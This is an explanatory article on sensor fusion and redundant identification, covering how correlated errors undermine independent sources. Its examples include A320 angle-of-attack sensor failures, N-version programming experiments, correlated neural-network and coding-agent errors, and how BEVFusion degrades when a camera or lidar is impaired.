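# Sensor fusion and redundant identification: how independent sources reduce misidentification, and how they fail together

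## How combining independent sources reduces misidentification

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate of what is present and where. Engineers use it to reduce misidentification, which means assigning a person or object the wrong identity or class, when a single sensor errs too often. It is used in self-driving cars and air defence and, with fingerprints and faces, at borders and in police work. A miss is a failure to report an object of the class sought when one is present, and a false alarm is a report of that class when none is. In biometrics, the recognition of people by bodily traits, a false alarm is usually called a false match.

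Redundancy means having more than one source that can make the same identification. In Satcom Guru's *737 AoA and Redundancy* (2019), the avionics engineer Peter Lemme says its purpose is both to recognise a failure and to keep operating despite one. Two sources are enough to recognise a failure, because a disagreement between them shows that something is wrong and the system can switch the function off. Two sources cannot show which one is at fault, so a designer adds a third to break the tie.

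Redundant sources don't have to differ in kind. Three copies of the same instrument are fully redundant, but they share any flaw in its design. Diversity means that redundant sources differ in physics, design, data or maker, and its purpose is to keep them from failing together. Lemme makes the same distinction within electronics, where duplicate hardware protects against the failure of a single part, while dissimilar processors protect against logic or circuit faults that identical ones would share.

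### What each sensor measures

A modality is a kind of sensing based on one physical effect. Cameras record the brightness and colour of light from each direction, and they are the only common sensors that can read a sign or tell a red lamp from a green one. A single camera does not measure distance, so software has to infer it from size, perspective or motion. Darkness, a low sun, fog or a dirty lens can also spoil the image.

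Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points. It works at night because it supplies its own light. Fog and spray scatter the pulses, very dark or mirror-like surfaces return few of them, and a distant pedestrian may produce only a few points. Radar times reflected radio waves and uses the shift in their frequency to measure how fast an object approaches or recedes. Fog hardly affects radar, but its picture is coarse, and two neighbouring objects can merge into one echo. A person also reflects far less of the signal than a car does, and a stationary vehicle is hard to separate from the bridges and signposts around it.

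A transponder is a radio aboard an aircraft that answers a coded question. Military forces call this exchange IFF, identification friend or foe. In *An Investigation of the Optimal Sensor Ensemble for Sensor Fusion*, Clemans (2004) explains that a reply identifies the target as friendly, while no reply leaves it unknown. A missing reply doesn't show that the target is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder wouldn't reply either.

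Whether two types of sensor are diverse depends on the hazard. Lidar complements a camera well in the dark, where the camera fails but lidar still works. Fog degrades both, because both depend on light passing through the air, so radar is the useful addition there.

### Where the combining happens

In feature-level fusion, a system merges the sensors' internal representations before one shared network classifies the object. A self-driving car, for example, can convert its camera images and lidar points into two grids of numbers covering the same patch of road, stack the grids, and pass the stack to a neural network that marks the cars and pedestrians. Evidence that is too weak to identify an object from either sensor alone can be enough when combined. However, there is no second classifier to correct the shared network's errors.

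In decision-level fusion, each source produces its own classification or score, and a rule combines the results. *Sensor Fusion Architectures for Ballistic Missile Defense* (Maurer, Schirmer and colleagues, 2006) describes a system of this kind designed at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. An interceptor has to pick out the re-entry vehicle, which carries the warhead, from objects that may include the spent booster, a control module and debris. A ground radar and an infrared seeker on the interceptor each classify the objects. The designers gave the sensors small, separate probability networks and combined the outputs, because one large network covering all the evidence might take too long to compute during an engagement. Separate classification also lets engineers test or replace one source without rebuilding the rest, but the fusion step can't use the detail that each source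 discards when it produces its result.

Either way, the system must first establish that both sensors are tracking the same object. Maurer and colleagues note that errors in the missile's position and pointing can shift all the infrared tracks relative to the radar tracks by a common offset. A wrong pairing would combine one object's radar echo with another object's infrared signal, and no later rule for combining the data can correct that error.

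### The arithmetic of joint error

If two detectors each miss 1% of the objects they should report, and their misses are independent, the probability that both miss the same object is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000.

This multiplication assumes conditional independence, which means that, given what the object really is, an error by one source doesn't change the probability that the other errs. The sources' readings will still be strongly related, because two good sensors should agree nearly all the time.

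Suppose that the mistakes are related after all. Let p be the miss rate of each detector and r the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when they always coincide. Then

P(both miss) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

The first term is the joint miss rate for independent detectors. The second is the covariance of the two misses, which measures how much more often they coincide than they would by chance. It equals r times p(1 − p), the variance of a yes-or-no event with probability p. With p = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the sum is 0.0001 + 0.00099, or about 0.11%. This is about eleven times the independent rate, although most statisticians would call a correlation of 0.1 weak. A correlation of only 0.01 doubles the joint rate. Once one detector has missed an object, the chance that the other also misses it is p + r(1 − p), which for r = 0.1 is 10.9% instead of 1%.

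Correlation accounts for a larger share of joint misses when the individual detectors are better, because p² shrinks much faster than r·p(1 − p) as p falls. At p = 0.01 and r = 0.1, that share is 91%.

An ordinary cause such as fog can produce a correlation of this size. In a hypothetical case, one object in a hundred appears in fog, and each detector misses a third of the objects in fog and about 0.67% of those in clear air. Within each kind of weather, the misses are independent. Each detector still misses 1% of objects overall, but both miss the same object about 0.12% of the time. The correlation is roughly 0.11, and 96% of the joint misses occur in fog. Engineers who tested the pair only on clear days would find that the detectors' misses were independent and predict a joint miss rate below 0.005%.

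Fog in this example is a mild form of common-cause failure, in which one event or defect disables or misleads several redundant sources at once. A power cut would be a more severe form. A less obvious form occurs when separately built classifiers tend to misclassify the same inputs.

A third detector allows a majority vote. Three independent detectors, each wrong 1% of the time, produce a wrong majority with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or about 0.03%. If the errors of every pair have a correlation of 0.1, the probability is between 0.11% and 0.33%, depending on how often all three fail at once. Designers seldom know these numbers beforehand. Clemans fused up to three correlated classifiers on generated data and handled this uncertainty by assigning a probability to each of a range of possible correlation levels, then comparing the ensembles by their expected rate of correct detection over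 that range.

### The rule decides which error falls

The arithmetic so far has counted only one kind of error. When sources can both miss targets and raise false alarms, adding a second source can make identification better or worse, depending on the rule for combining their results. Suppose 10,000 objects include 100 targets, and each source independently misses 5% of the targets and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other objects.

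| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Found, of 100 sought | False alarms among 9,900 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source alone | 5% | 5% | 95 | 495 |
| Either of two suffices | 0.25% | 9.75% | nearly 100 | 965 |
| Both must agree | 9.75% | 0.25% | 90 | 25 |
| Two of three | 0.73% | 0.73% | 99 | 72 |

If a detection by either source is enough to raise an alarm, the system misses an object only when both sources miss it, which happens 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). But a false alarm from either source is then a false alarm for the whole system, so the false alarm rate is 9.75% (1 − 0.95 × 0.95). Requiring both sources to agree swaps the two rates. A majority vote makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single source, but it requires a third instrument.

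The right rule depends on the consequences of each kind of error. A car that brakes for pedestrians might act on either sensor's report, even though it will sometimes brake needlessly. A gunner deciding whether an aircraft is hostile has reason to require that the sources agree. Clemans cites a report to Congress that friendly fire killed 35 Americans and wounded 72 in the 1991 Gulf War, and that misidentification or poor coordination apparently caused about 68% of the incidents.

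The Boeing 737 illustrates both rules. Its stall warning, as Lemme describes it on Satcom Guru, consists of two independent systems, each with its own sensor for the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. Either system can sound the warning, so it still works if one sensor dies, but one faulty sensor can cause a false alarm. MCAS is the software on the 737 MAX that pushes the nose down when that angle grows too large. After the Lion Air and Ethiopian crashes, Boeing proposed the opposite rule for MCAS, comparing both sensors to reveal any single failure. Lemme's general principle is that doing nothing is the safest response to a failure. That holds for MCAS, which the pilots can fly without, but not for a system such as the stall warning, where doing nothing could leave the pilots unaware of a stall.

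When the sources' errors are correlated, these rules raise or lower the error rates by less. If the second source copies the first, every two-source rule in the table gives 5% misses and 5% false alarms, the same as one source alone.

### Combining strengths of evidence

A vote counts a barely convincing reading the same as an overwhelming one. Bayes' theorem keeps the difference. Maurer and colleagues write it for an object of type X and a measured infrared intensity I:

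P(X | I) = P(I | X) · P(X) / P(I)

The probability of the type given the reading equals the probability of the reading given the type, times the probability of the type before the reading, divided by the overall probability of the reading. With two hypotheses, odds are easier to use. The likelihood ratio of a reading is how many times more probable the reading is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio of each reading in turn gives the updated odds.

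Suppose the prior odds that an object belongs to the class sought are 1:100, and two independent readings each have a likelihood ratio of 20. The odds become 20 × 20 : 100, or 4:1, a probability of 80%. If the second reading is instead a copy of the first, as when two databases hold the same photograph, it adds no information, and the odds rise only to 20:100, or 1:5. An operator who counts both readings anyway will report 80% confidence when the probability is only 17%.

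When two sources' errors are partly correlated, the second reading still adds evidence, but less than an independent reading would. The correct multiplier for the odds is the second reading's likelihood ratio given the first reading. A detector with 5% misses and 5% false alarms has a likelihood ratio of 95/5, or 19, when it reports the class sought. If the errors of two such detectors have a correlation of 0.1, the second positive report has a likelihood ratio of about 6.6 instead of 19. With prior odds of 1:100, two positive reports then give odds of about 5:4, compared with nearly 4:1 if the errors were independent.

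When the shared influence is known, it can be included in the model. Maurer and colleagues tried this on simulated radar measurements of a cone, roughly the shape of a re-entry vehicle, and a cylinder, roughly that of the control module. Measurements such as apparent length all change with the angle from which the radar views the object, so a view that distorts one can distort the others. One network treated the measurements as independent given the object's type. Another estimated the viewing angle along with the type, much as one might separate the foggy cases from the clear ones in the earlier example. Both networks told the shapes apart accurately, but the one that estimated the angle did better, even with fewer measurements. The best configuration used four measurements and was right 99.9% of the time. That figure overstates how well the method would work in practice, because the data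 contained no noise and the designers tested the networks on the same data they had used to set the probabilities, a weakness they acknowledge.

They also report that networks which assume independence often outperform more complex ones. This makes sense because a network only has to rank objects correctly to choose the likeliest one, and double-counted evidence often leaves the ranking intact. But a system that acts when a probability passes a threshold needs that probability to be accurate, and double counting inflates it.

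### The Airbus lost off Perpignan

The Airbus A320 has three vanes on its fuselage that measure its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. The vanes measure a quantity rather than identify an object, but the logic of redundancy is the same. *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, from the French air accident investigation bureau (BEA), describes a flight on 27 November 2008 to check an A320's systems before its return from lease. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed the fuselage without properly covering the sensors. According to Flight Safety Foundation, water inside sensors 1 and 2 froze on their bearings soon after the aircraft reached about 32,000 feet, and both vanes stuck at angles normal for cruising flight.

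Albright's *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* reproduces the bureau's findings. The vanes had stuck at almost the same moment and angle, 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, and the monitoring system gave the crew no warning. Later, at about 3,000 feet, the pilots slowed the aircraft to check that its automatic stall protections would engage, but with two vanes frozen, they could not. Sensor 3 was working and set off the stall warning at 99 knots, but the crew lost control, and all seven people aboard died. The crew's lack of training for such flights also contributed, as did their decision to improvise the check at a fraction of the 14,000 feet that Airbus specified.

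Satcom Guru treats the Perpignan accident as proof that two failed sensors can outvote a good one. BFU (2015), a report by the German investigation bureau, relays the manufacturer's account of how this vote works on an Airbus A321, whose sensors 1 and 2 froze near Pamplona in November 2014. The flight computers compare each sensor's value with the mean of all three and reject one that differs too much. As long as sensors 1 and 2 pass this check, the computers use only those two in their later calculations. If the Perpignan aircraft followed the same rule, the correct value from sensor 3 could not have triggered the protections, whether or not the computers had rejected it.

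On the A321, the same kind of fault produced the opposite error. The protections engaged when nothing was wrong and forced the nose down, until the aircraft was descending at 4,000 feet a minute. The computers rejected the healthy third sensor, and a fault message identified it. The crew switched off that sensor's data unit, which had no effect. Technicians on the ground compared the three values and suspected that the two matching ones were wrong. After the crew switched off data unit 2, the aircraft flew normally and landed safely. All three sensors had the same maker and part number. The US Department of Transportation later required operators of the A320 family to install flight computers better able to detect blocked sensors, including several blocked at once.

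The A320 at Perpignan did have a check that used more diverse sources. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel burned. According to Albright's extracts, the two results diverged and a message to check the weight appeared on a cockpit display, but nobody noticed it.

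## Independently built programs and neural networks that fail on the same inputs

The two sensors that froze on the A321 had the same maker and part number. One precaution is to have different people design each source, in the hope that they will make different mistakes. In software, this is called N-version programming. Several teams write a program from the same specification without consulting each other, all the versions run on the same input, and the system adopts the majority answer.

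The idea of using redundancy to improve reliability comes from hardware, where duplicate parts rarely wear out at the same moment. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) point out in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* that redundancy doesn't automatically help software in the same way, because software fails from faults in its design. The value of redundant software depends on whether separate teams make mistakes that show up on different inputs.

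### The Knight and Leveson experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) was the first rigorous test of whether separately written programs fail independently. By then, the Airbus A310 used two such programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways used two to control signals around Gothenburg.

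Knight and Leveson had twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 points that represent radar echoes and checks fifteen geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. It then decides whether the echoes come from a threat and whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson had corrected ambiguities in the specification that an earlier experiment exposed. They told the students not to discuss the work and answered questions only by email.

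Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Every program got a different set, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests. A program failed a case if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from the reference program's.

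Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together in about 126 of the million test cases, a figure derived from the published test statistic. Two or more actually failed together in 1,255 cases, including two cases in which eight programs failed.

Programs written far apart also failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed 323 times and one Irvine program failed 936 times. The Irvine program failed on all 323 cases where the Virginia program failed, whereas independent failures would have coincided about 0.3 times on average. The correlation between their failures, measured as in the joint-error formula given earlier, was about 0.59.

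Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. One of these shared faults arose when programmers had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. Several did this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is either zero or 180 degrees if the points are in line, and more than one programmer checked for only one of those values. This omission caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

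Knight and Leveson offered two explanations for the common faults. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places. The students' answers supported this, since they named surprisingly similar parts as the most difficult. Alternatively, compilers and ordinary testing may catch careless slips peculiar to one programmer but miss misconceptions that many share. Knight and Leveson doubted that the specification caused the common faults, because these were subtle and none seemed to arise from an ambiguity in it. They also limited their conclusion to this one application.

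### The dispute, and what several versions are still worth

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped propose N-version programming, and his former students. They argued that the experiment tested a casual classroom process on a small problem, and that disciplined development would have removed most of the faults. They also cited a UCLA study in which programmers worked in six languages and only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

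Knight and Leveson argued in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults measures the wrong thing, because a vote goes wrong when programs fail on the same input. In their own experiment, quite different faults in unrelated parts of the code had sometimes caused joint failures. The UCLA group had published no failure rates for its six programs, so nobody could test them for independence. Its 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms, which left less room for the programs to differ. The strongest part of the reply is a replication by a NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of the critics. The group collected the same kind of data on 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence.

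Several versions can still be more reliable than one. According to the reply, the average program in the 1986 experiment failed in 7 cases out of 10,000, while the average group of three, deciding by majority vote, failed in 4 out of 100,000. Voting cut the failure rate by a factor of about 17. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about one in a million. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) credit Hatton with arguing that such gains can justify using several versions even when their failures are correlated.

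Knight and Leveson noted that only one university experiment had compared N-version programming with alternatives, so the same money might do more good if spent on better testing or formal proof. They also objected to relying on it for the reliability that aviation regulators demand of critical systems, about one failure in a billion hours, because nobody had shown that it could guarantee that rate.

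### Why independent work produces dependent failures

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a model in 1985 that accounts for these results. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) summarises their theory, in which independently built programs fail on the same inputs because some inputs are hard for everyone.

Let θ(x) be the probability that a version, drawn at random from all those that programmers might write, fails on input x. Two versions drawn independently both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

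P(one version fails) = E[θ]

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The first term, E[θ]², is the rate at which the versions would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs from one input to another. Unless every input is equally hard, the variance is positive and the versions fail together more often than that, even if their developers had no contact with each other.

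Suppose that 1% of road scenes defeat half of all versions and the other 99% defeat 0.5% of them. Each version then fails in 0.995% of scenes. Independence predicts that two versions fail together in about 0.01% of scenes. The model gives

0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.005² ≈ 0.0025

or 0.25%, about 25 times as often. The hard scenes account for 99% of these joint failures. The earlier example of a camera and a lidar in fog works the same way.

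Adding more versions to the vote cannot bring the failure rate below 0.5%. With three versions, the majority is wrong in about 0.51% of scenes, roughly half the failure rate of one version. Each version has an even chance of failing in a hard scene, so a majority of five or fifty is also wrong in half of those scenes.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions that teams build by deliberately different methods. If method A has difficulty θA(x) and method B has θB(x), then

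P(both fail) = E[θA] · E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose each method still has 1% of scenes in which it fails half the time, but these scenes differ between A and B. Each version fails as often as before, but they fail together in only 0.0075% of scenes, which is slightly better than independence. This is the theoretical case for diversity, but the benefit disappears if the same scenes are hard for both methods.

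### Neural networks trained for the same task

Two neural networks that learn the same task from examples are much like two programs written from one specification. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, measured how often such networks fail on the same inputs. They trained pairs of small image classifiers on handwritten letters and on photographs of ten kinds of animal and machine. They varied the training data, the architecture and the method of setting the starting weights within each pair.

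| Pair of networks | Error correlation, letters | Error correlation, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Same data, architecture and starting method | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Different architecture and starting method, same data | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Different data, same architecture and starting method | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| All three different | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Only separate training data made a clear difference. Even when all three varied, if one network misread a letter, the other also misread it about 62% of the time, compared with an overall error rate of 10%.

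Gottschalk and colleagues then checked whether shared difficulty explained the correlation. They sorted the images into eight groups by the uncertainty of the two networks' outputs, a rough measure of difficulty. If difficulty alone explained the correlation, it should have disappeared within each group. It was still between 0.23 and 0.45 in the most uncertain group, and close to 1 among the images that the networks classified most confidently. High confidence from both networks therefore did not indicate that the second had independently confirmed the first.

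Training the networks to differ helped only a little. The researchers penalised each network for giving high probability to the other's wrong answers. A mild penalty lowered the correlation on letters to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point, from 93.5%. A heavy penalty lowered the correlation to below 0.3 but reduced the networks' average individual accuracy from 91% to about 72%.

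Combining networks improved accuracy more when each network received a different input. In another experiment, five networks each received a flat image of a 3D model of a handwritten digit, viewed from a different angle. Their errors had an average correlation of about 0.24, and combining all five gave 89% accuracy, compared with 82% for the best single network. When five networks were all given the same letter images, combining them raised accuracy only from 91% to 92%.

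The five views are a weak substitute for real sensors because they all came from the same point cloud, whereas a radar and a camera rely on different physical effects. Gottschalk and colleagues say their findings don't directly apply to cameras, lidar and radar. The correlation for a real car could be higher or lower than 0.24.

Larger differences in method can make errors less correlated even when the data are the same. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained several kinds of model on the same photographs. The errors of two convolutional networks, a design made for images, were strongly correlated with each other but only weakly with those of the other kinds of model. Language models that they adapted to classify financial news showed more widespread correlations, which they attribute to the models' similar architecture. The image models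 learned from only 2,000 pictures and nobody tuned them for accuracy, so the pattern is more informative than the exact values. It fits Littlewood and Miller's argument, since adding a layer to a network changes the method much less than switching to a different kind of model.

### Programs written by coding agents

Coding agents are language models equipped to write, run and correct programs. They make extra versions cheap to produce, which removes one of the old objections to N-version programming. Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with its original specification, using 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language. 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests.

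More than half of the 48 programs never failed in a million cases. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 115 cases, but Ron and colleagues observed 429. Programs often failed identically even when they were written in different languages. Of 146 such pairs in which both programs had failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake again concerned geometry. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller one can enclose them if they form an obtuse triangle.

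Majority voting cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of that gain came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average program failed about 173 times. Voting couldn't remove the shared mistake, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models write programs in five programming languages. They used 224 programming-contest problems because a single problem might be unusual. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests and compared the rest in pairs. On ordinary inputs, about 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would produce. On extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem allows, the figure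 rose to about 72%.

Voting among five programs raised the proportion of fully correct results from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same language model, the figure was only 24%. Using different models helped far more than changing the programming language or the wording of the request. Even so, the best combination of two models reached 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 that the strongest model reached alone. The twelve models tested didn't include the largest ones available, so these figures may not hold for stronger models.

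Different failures can also have a common cause. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, yet most relied on the same mistaken shortcut. A measure based only on which tests failed would have overstated how diverse these programs were.

### Two checks with the same definitions

In Rovai's own case, the two checks were connected much more directly. He had built software to compare two public catalogues of objects in Earth orbit. The software counted each kind of discrepancy twice, once with Python code that read the source files and once with queries to a database of about 2.3 million statements. It would report an error if the two counts differed. The counts agreed on all seven published figures, but three of those figures were wrong.

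The largest error was in the number of objects that one catalogue listed as still in orbit and the other as gone. Both methods gave 932, but Rovai later put the figure at 220. Both methods had imported the same list of status codes for objects that were gone, and they treated every other code, including "docked", as meaning still in orbit. The spacecraft Gemini 8, for example, docked with another vehicle and later landed. One catalogue ended its record at the docking and the other recorded the landing, so the software counted a false disagreement.

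The two methods used different programming languages and data structures, but they necessarily interpreted each code the same way. Knight and Leveson had warned about relying on this kind of agreement in 1986. Advocates of N-version programming had proposed testing safety-critical software by running two versions on many cases and assuming that any answer both gave was correct. Such a test can't detect an error that both versions make.

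Rovai also asked three language models from one family to write an independent check of the faulty count. Of the 75 programs they wrote, 72 returned the same wrong figure, 932. Thirty of the requests included the catalogue's definitions of its codes, but 29 of the resulting programs still gave the wrong figure. Only one of the 75 programs would have exposed the mistake. The test covers a single task, but it shows that models asked for an independent check may not produce one.

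### Testing redundant subsystems separately

Some developers of self-driving cars hope that redundancy will also make it easier to prove that a car is safe. They reason that if two subsystems can each detect other road users, and a crash requires both to fail, then neither has to be extremely reliable. Engineers could then test each one separately over a manageable distance and multiply the failure rates.

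German traffic in 2019 had about one death per 250 million kilometres. In their most favourable scenario, Gottschalk and colleagues require automated driving to be ten times safer and allow perception only half of the remaining risk, so the car's perception may cause no more than one death per 5 billion kilometres. Supporting that claim with 95% confidence would take about 15 billion kilometres of test driving without a fatal failure.

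With two independent subsystems, each may fail once in about 71,000 kilometres, because

1/71,000 × 1/71,000 ≈ 1/5,000,000,000

The two separate tests then require about 520,000 kilometres in total, a reduction by a factor of almost 29,000. That total allows for the higher confidence each test needs when the claim depends on both.

Now suppose that the failures have a correlation of only 0.01. The joint-error formula gives one joint failure in about 7 million kilometres, some 700 times the permitted rate. Both subsystems would have passed their tests, yet the car would be about 35 times as dangerous as an average human driver, on the assumption that every joint failure is fatal. To meet the target despite the correlation, each subsystem would have to be much more reliable, and the tests would have to be longer:

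| Correlation between failures | Permitted failures of each subsystem | Total distance for two separate tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | one in 71,000 km | 0.52 million km |
| 0.01 | one in 50 million km | 370 million km |
| 0.25 | one in 1.25 billion km | 9.2 billion km |
| 0.58 | one in 2.9 billion km | 21 billion km |

The last two correlations are close to the ones Gottschalk and colleagues measured for different views and for separate training data. At a correlation of 0.58, testing the subsystems separately takes longer than testing the whole car. Recording both subsystems on the same drives would halve the distances, but testing would still take billions of kilometres at either correlation.

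These correlations are limited evidence against separate testing, because they come from networks that fail on 10% or more of their inputs, while a car's subsystems would fail far less often. Failures of different sensors may also well be less correlated. But rare failures can still be correlated: the two programs from Virginia and Irvine each failed in fewer than one case in a thousand, and their failures had a correlation of 0.59.

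Multiplying the subsystems' failure rates is approximately right only if the correlation between their failures is no larger than the failure rate of each, here about 1 in 71,000. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that demonstrating such a small correlation takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. Independent subsystems would fail together only once in 5 billion kilometres, so engineers would have to drive billions of kilometres to show that they don't fail together more often. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli at NASA similarly found that experiments can't justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently when the software must be reliable enough for life-critical use.

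Separate tests can still find faults in each subsystem. Eckhardt and Lee's model suggests looking for joint failures in hard scenes, where both subsystems are most likely to fail. In the earlier example, engineers who tested only in the hardest 1% of scenes would find joint failures about 100 times as fast, but they would first have to know which scenes those are. Gottschalk and colleagues include apparently harmless scenes in their estimate because fatal accidents involving automated driving systems have begun in situations that a person would not have considered dangerous.

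## Camera, lidar and radar fusion in fog, rain and with a failed sensor

A camera and a lidar depend on different physical effects, so they should both miss the same object less often than two neural networks given the same images. But feature-level fusion can lose part of that advantage, because engineers usually train the shared network on scenes in which every sensor worked.

*BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector of this kind for cameras and lidar. It combines data from the two sensors on a map of the road seen from above, and BEV stands for bird's-eye view. Other researchers have since tested it with dirty lenses, missing laser points and misaligned sensors, which makes it a useful example of how fusion fails.

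### How BEVFusion combines images and laser points

The system starts with six camera images, which together cover all directions around the car, and one cloud of lidar points. An image network reduces each image to a coarse grid of 32 by 88 positions. For each position, it calculates a list of numbers, called features, that describe the contents of that patch of the image.

The network also estimates how far away each patch is by assigning a probability to each of 118 possible distances, from 1 to 60 metres in half-metre steps. It then places a copy of the patch's features at each distance along the line of sight and multiplies the copy by the probability of that distance. If the network gives 20 metres a probability of 70% and 20.5 metres 30%, it multiplies the copies at those distances by 0.7 and 0.3. The six cameras produce about two million of these copies. The system divides the road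 into square cells, for example 40 centimetres wide, and combines all the features that fall in the same cell, whatever their height.

Lidar points already have a position in space. A second network divides the space around the car into small boxes, calculates features from the points in each box, and flattens the result onto the same overhead map.

Each cell now has camera features and lidar features, which the system stacks. A convolutional network then combines each cell's stacked features with those of its neighbours. From the result, a detection head produces one map for each class of object, with peaks where the centres of those objects probably lie. It also estimates each object's size, direction and speed, which gives a set of labelled 3D boxes.

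Many earlier designs attached image features to individual lidar points rather than to an overhead map. Liu and colleagues calculate that with a 32-beam lidar, only about 5% of image features match a point, and the rest are lost. The overhead map keeps all of them, so a distant pedestrian can still appear on it even if no laser pulse has returned from them.

### Calibration and timing

The system needs the exact position, direction and lens properties of each camera to place image features on the map. Engineers measure these values when they calibrate the car. BEVFusion computes in advance which map cell corresponds to each image position and distance, and stores the results in a table. This helped cut projection time from more than 500 milliseconds to 12, but the table is correct only while the cameras don't move relative to the car.

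If a knock turns one camera by a degree, the camera features of an object 50 metres away shift sideways by about 87 centimetres, or two cells. A pedestrian's camera features and laser points then fall in different places. The lidar data are still accurate, but the network learned from examples in which features and points coincided. It now receives features that look like a person where the lidar found nothing solid, and laser points from a small solid object where the camera features look like empty road, so each sensor's evidence counts against the other's.

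Liu and colleagues included the convolutional network partly because errors in the estimated distance already put some camera features in the wrong cell. The network can correct small shifts, but it isn't trained to correct shifts larger than those in its training data.

Timing errors have the same effect on anything that moves. In the cars that recorded the widely used *nuScenes* dataset (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), the lidar turns 20 times a second, and each camera is synchronised with it by taking a picture as the laser sweeps past the middle of the camera's view. If a picture came one lidar turn (50 milliseconds) late, a vehicle approaching at a relative speed of 100 km/h would have moved 1.4 metres. Kårefjärds, Wozniak and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Robust Sensor Fusion Step for 3D Object Detection*, list poor calibration, calibration that drifts in use, and sensors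 that record at different rates as causes of such misalignment.

### How the benchmarks score a detector

The nuScenes dataset contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore. Researchers usually report results on its validation set of 150 scenes, which, according to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), has about 122,000 labelled objects within range. Detectors have to find ten classes of object.

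A detection counts as correct if it has the right class and its centre is close enough to the real object's centre, measured along the ground. Caesar and colleagues chose this rule instead of box overlap because pedestrians and bicycles take up so little ground that a small position error can leave no overlap.

Precision is the proportion of reported objects that are correct, and recall is the proportion of real objects that the detector finds. If the detector reports objects at a lower level of confidence, recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, leaving out the parts where either is below 10%. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the mean of this figure over the ten classes and over four distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. The nuScenes detection score, or NDS, also rewards accurate measurement:

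NDS = (5 · mAP + Σ(1 − min(1, error))) / 10

The sum covers the average errors in position, size, direction, speed and attributes, such as whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing. Researchers usually give both scores as percentages.

BEVFusion's mAP of 68.5 combines misses and false alarms, so it isn't the percentage of objects found. mAP scores also don't show whether the camera and the lidar miss the same objects, so they can't be used in the earlier formula for joint error.

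### One degraded sensor at a time

Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, degraded either the camera or the lidar input to the trained model without retraining it. They blurred the parts of each nuScenes image that dirt on the lens would cover, using dirt patterns from a dataset of soiled lenses. For the lidar, they deleted a random share of the points to imitate fog or heavy rain.

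With cameras alone, the blur reduced mAP from 35.6 to 20.9. With both sensors, it reduced mAP only from 68.5 to 65.7, which is still slightly better than the 64.7 that lidar achieved alone. Losing lidar points did more damage:

| Lidar points deleted | mAP, lidar alone | mAP, lidar and clean cameras |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7 | 68.5 |
| 30% | 62.6 | 67.3 |
| 60% | 56.9 | 64.0 |
| 80% | 48.1 | 59.1 |
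| 90% | 34.1 | 50.1 |

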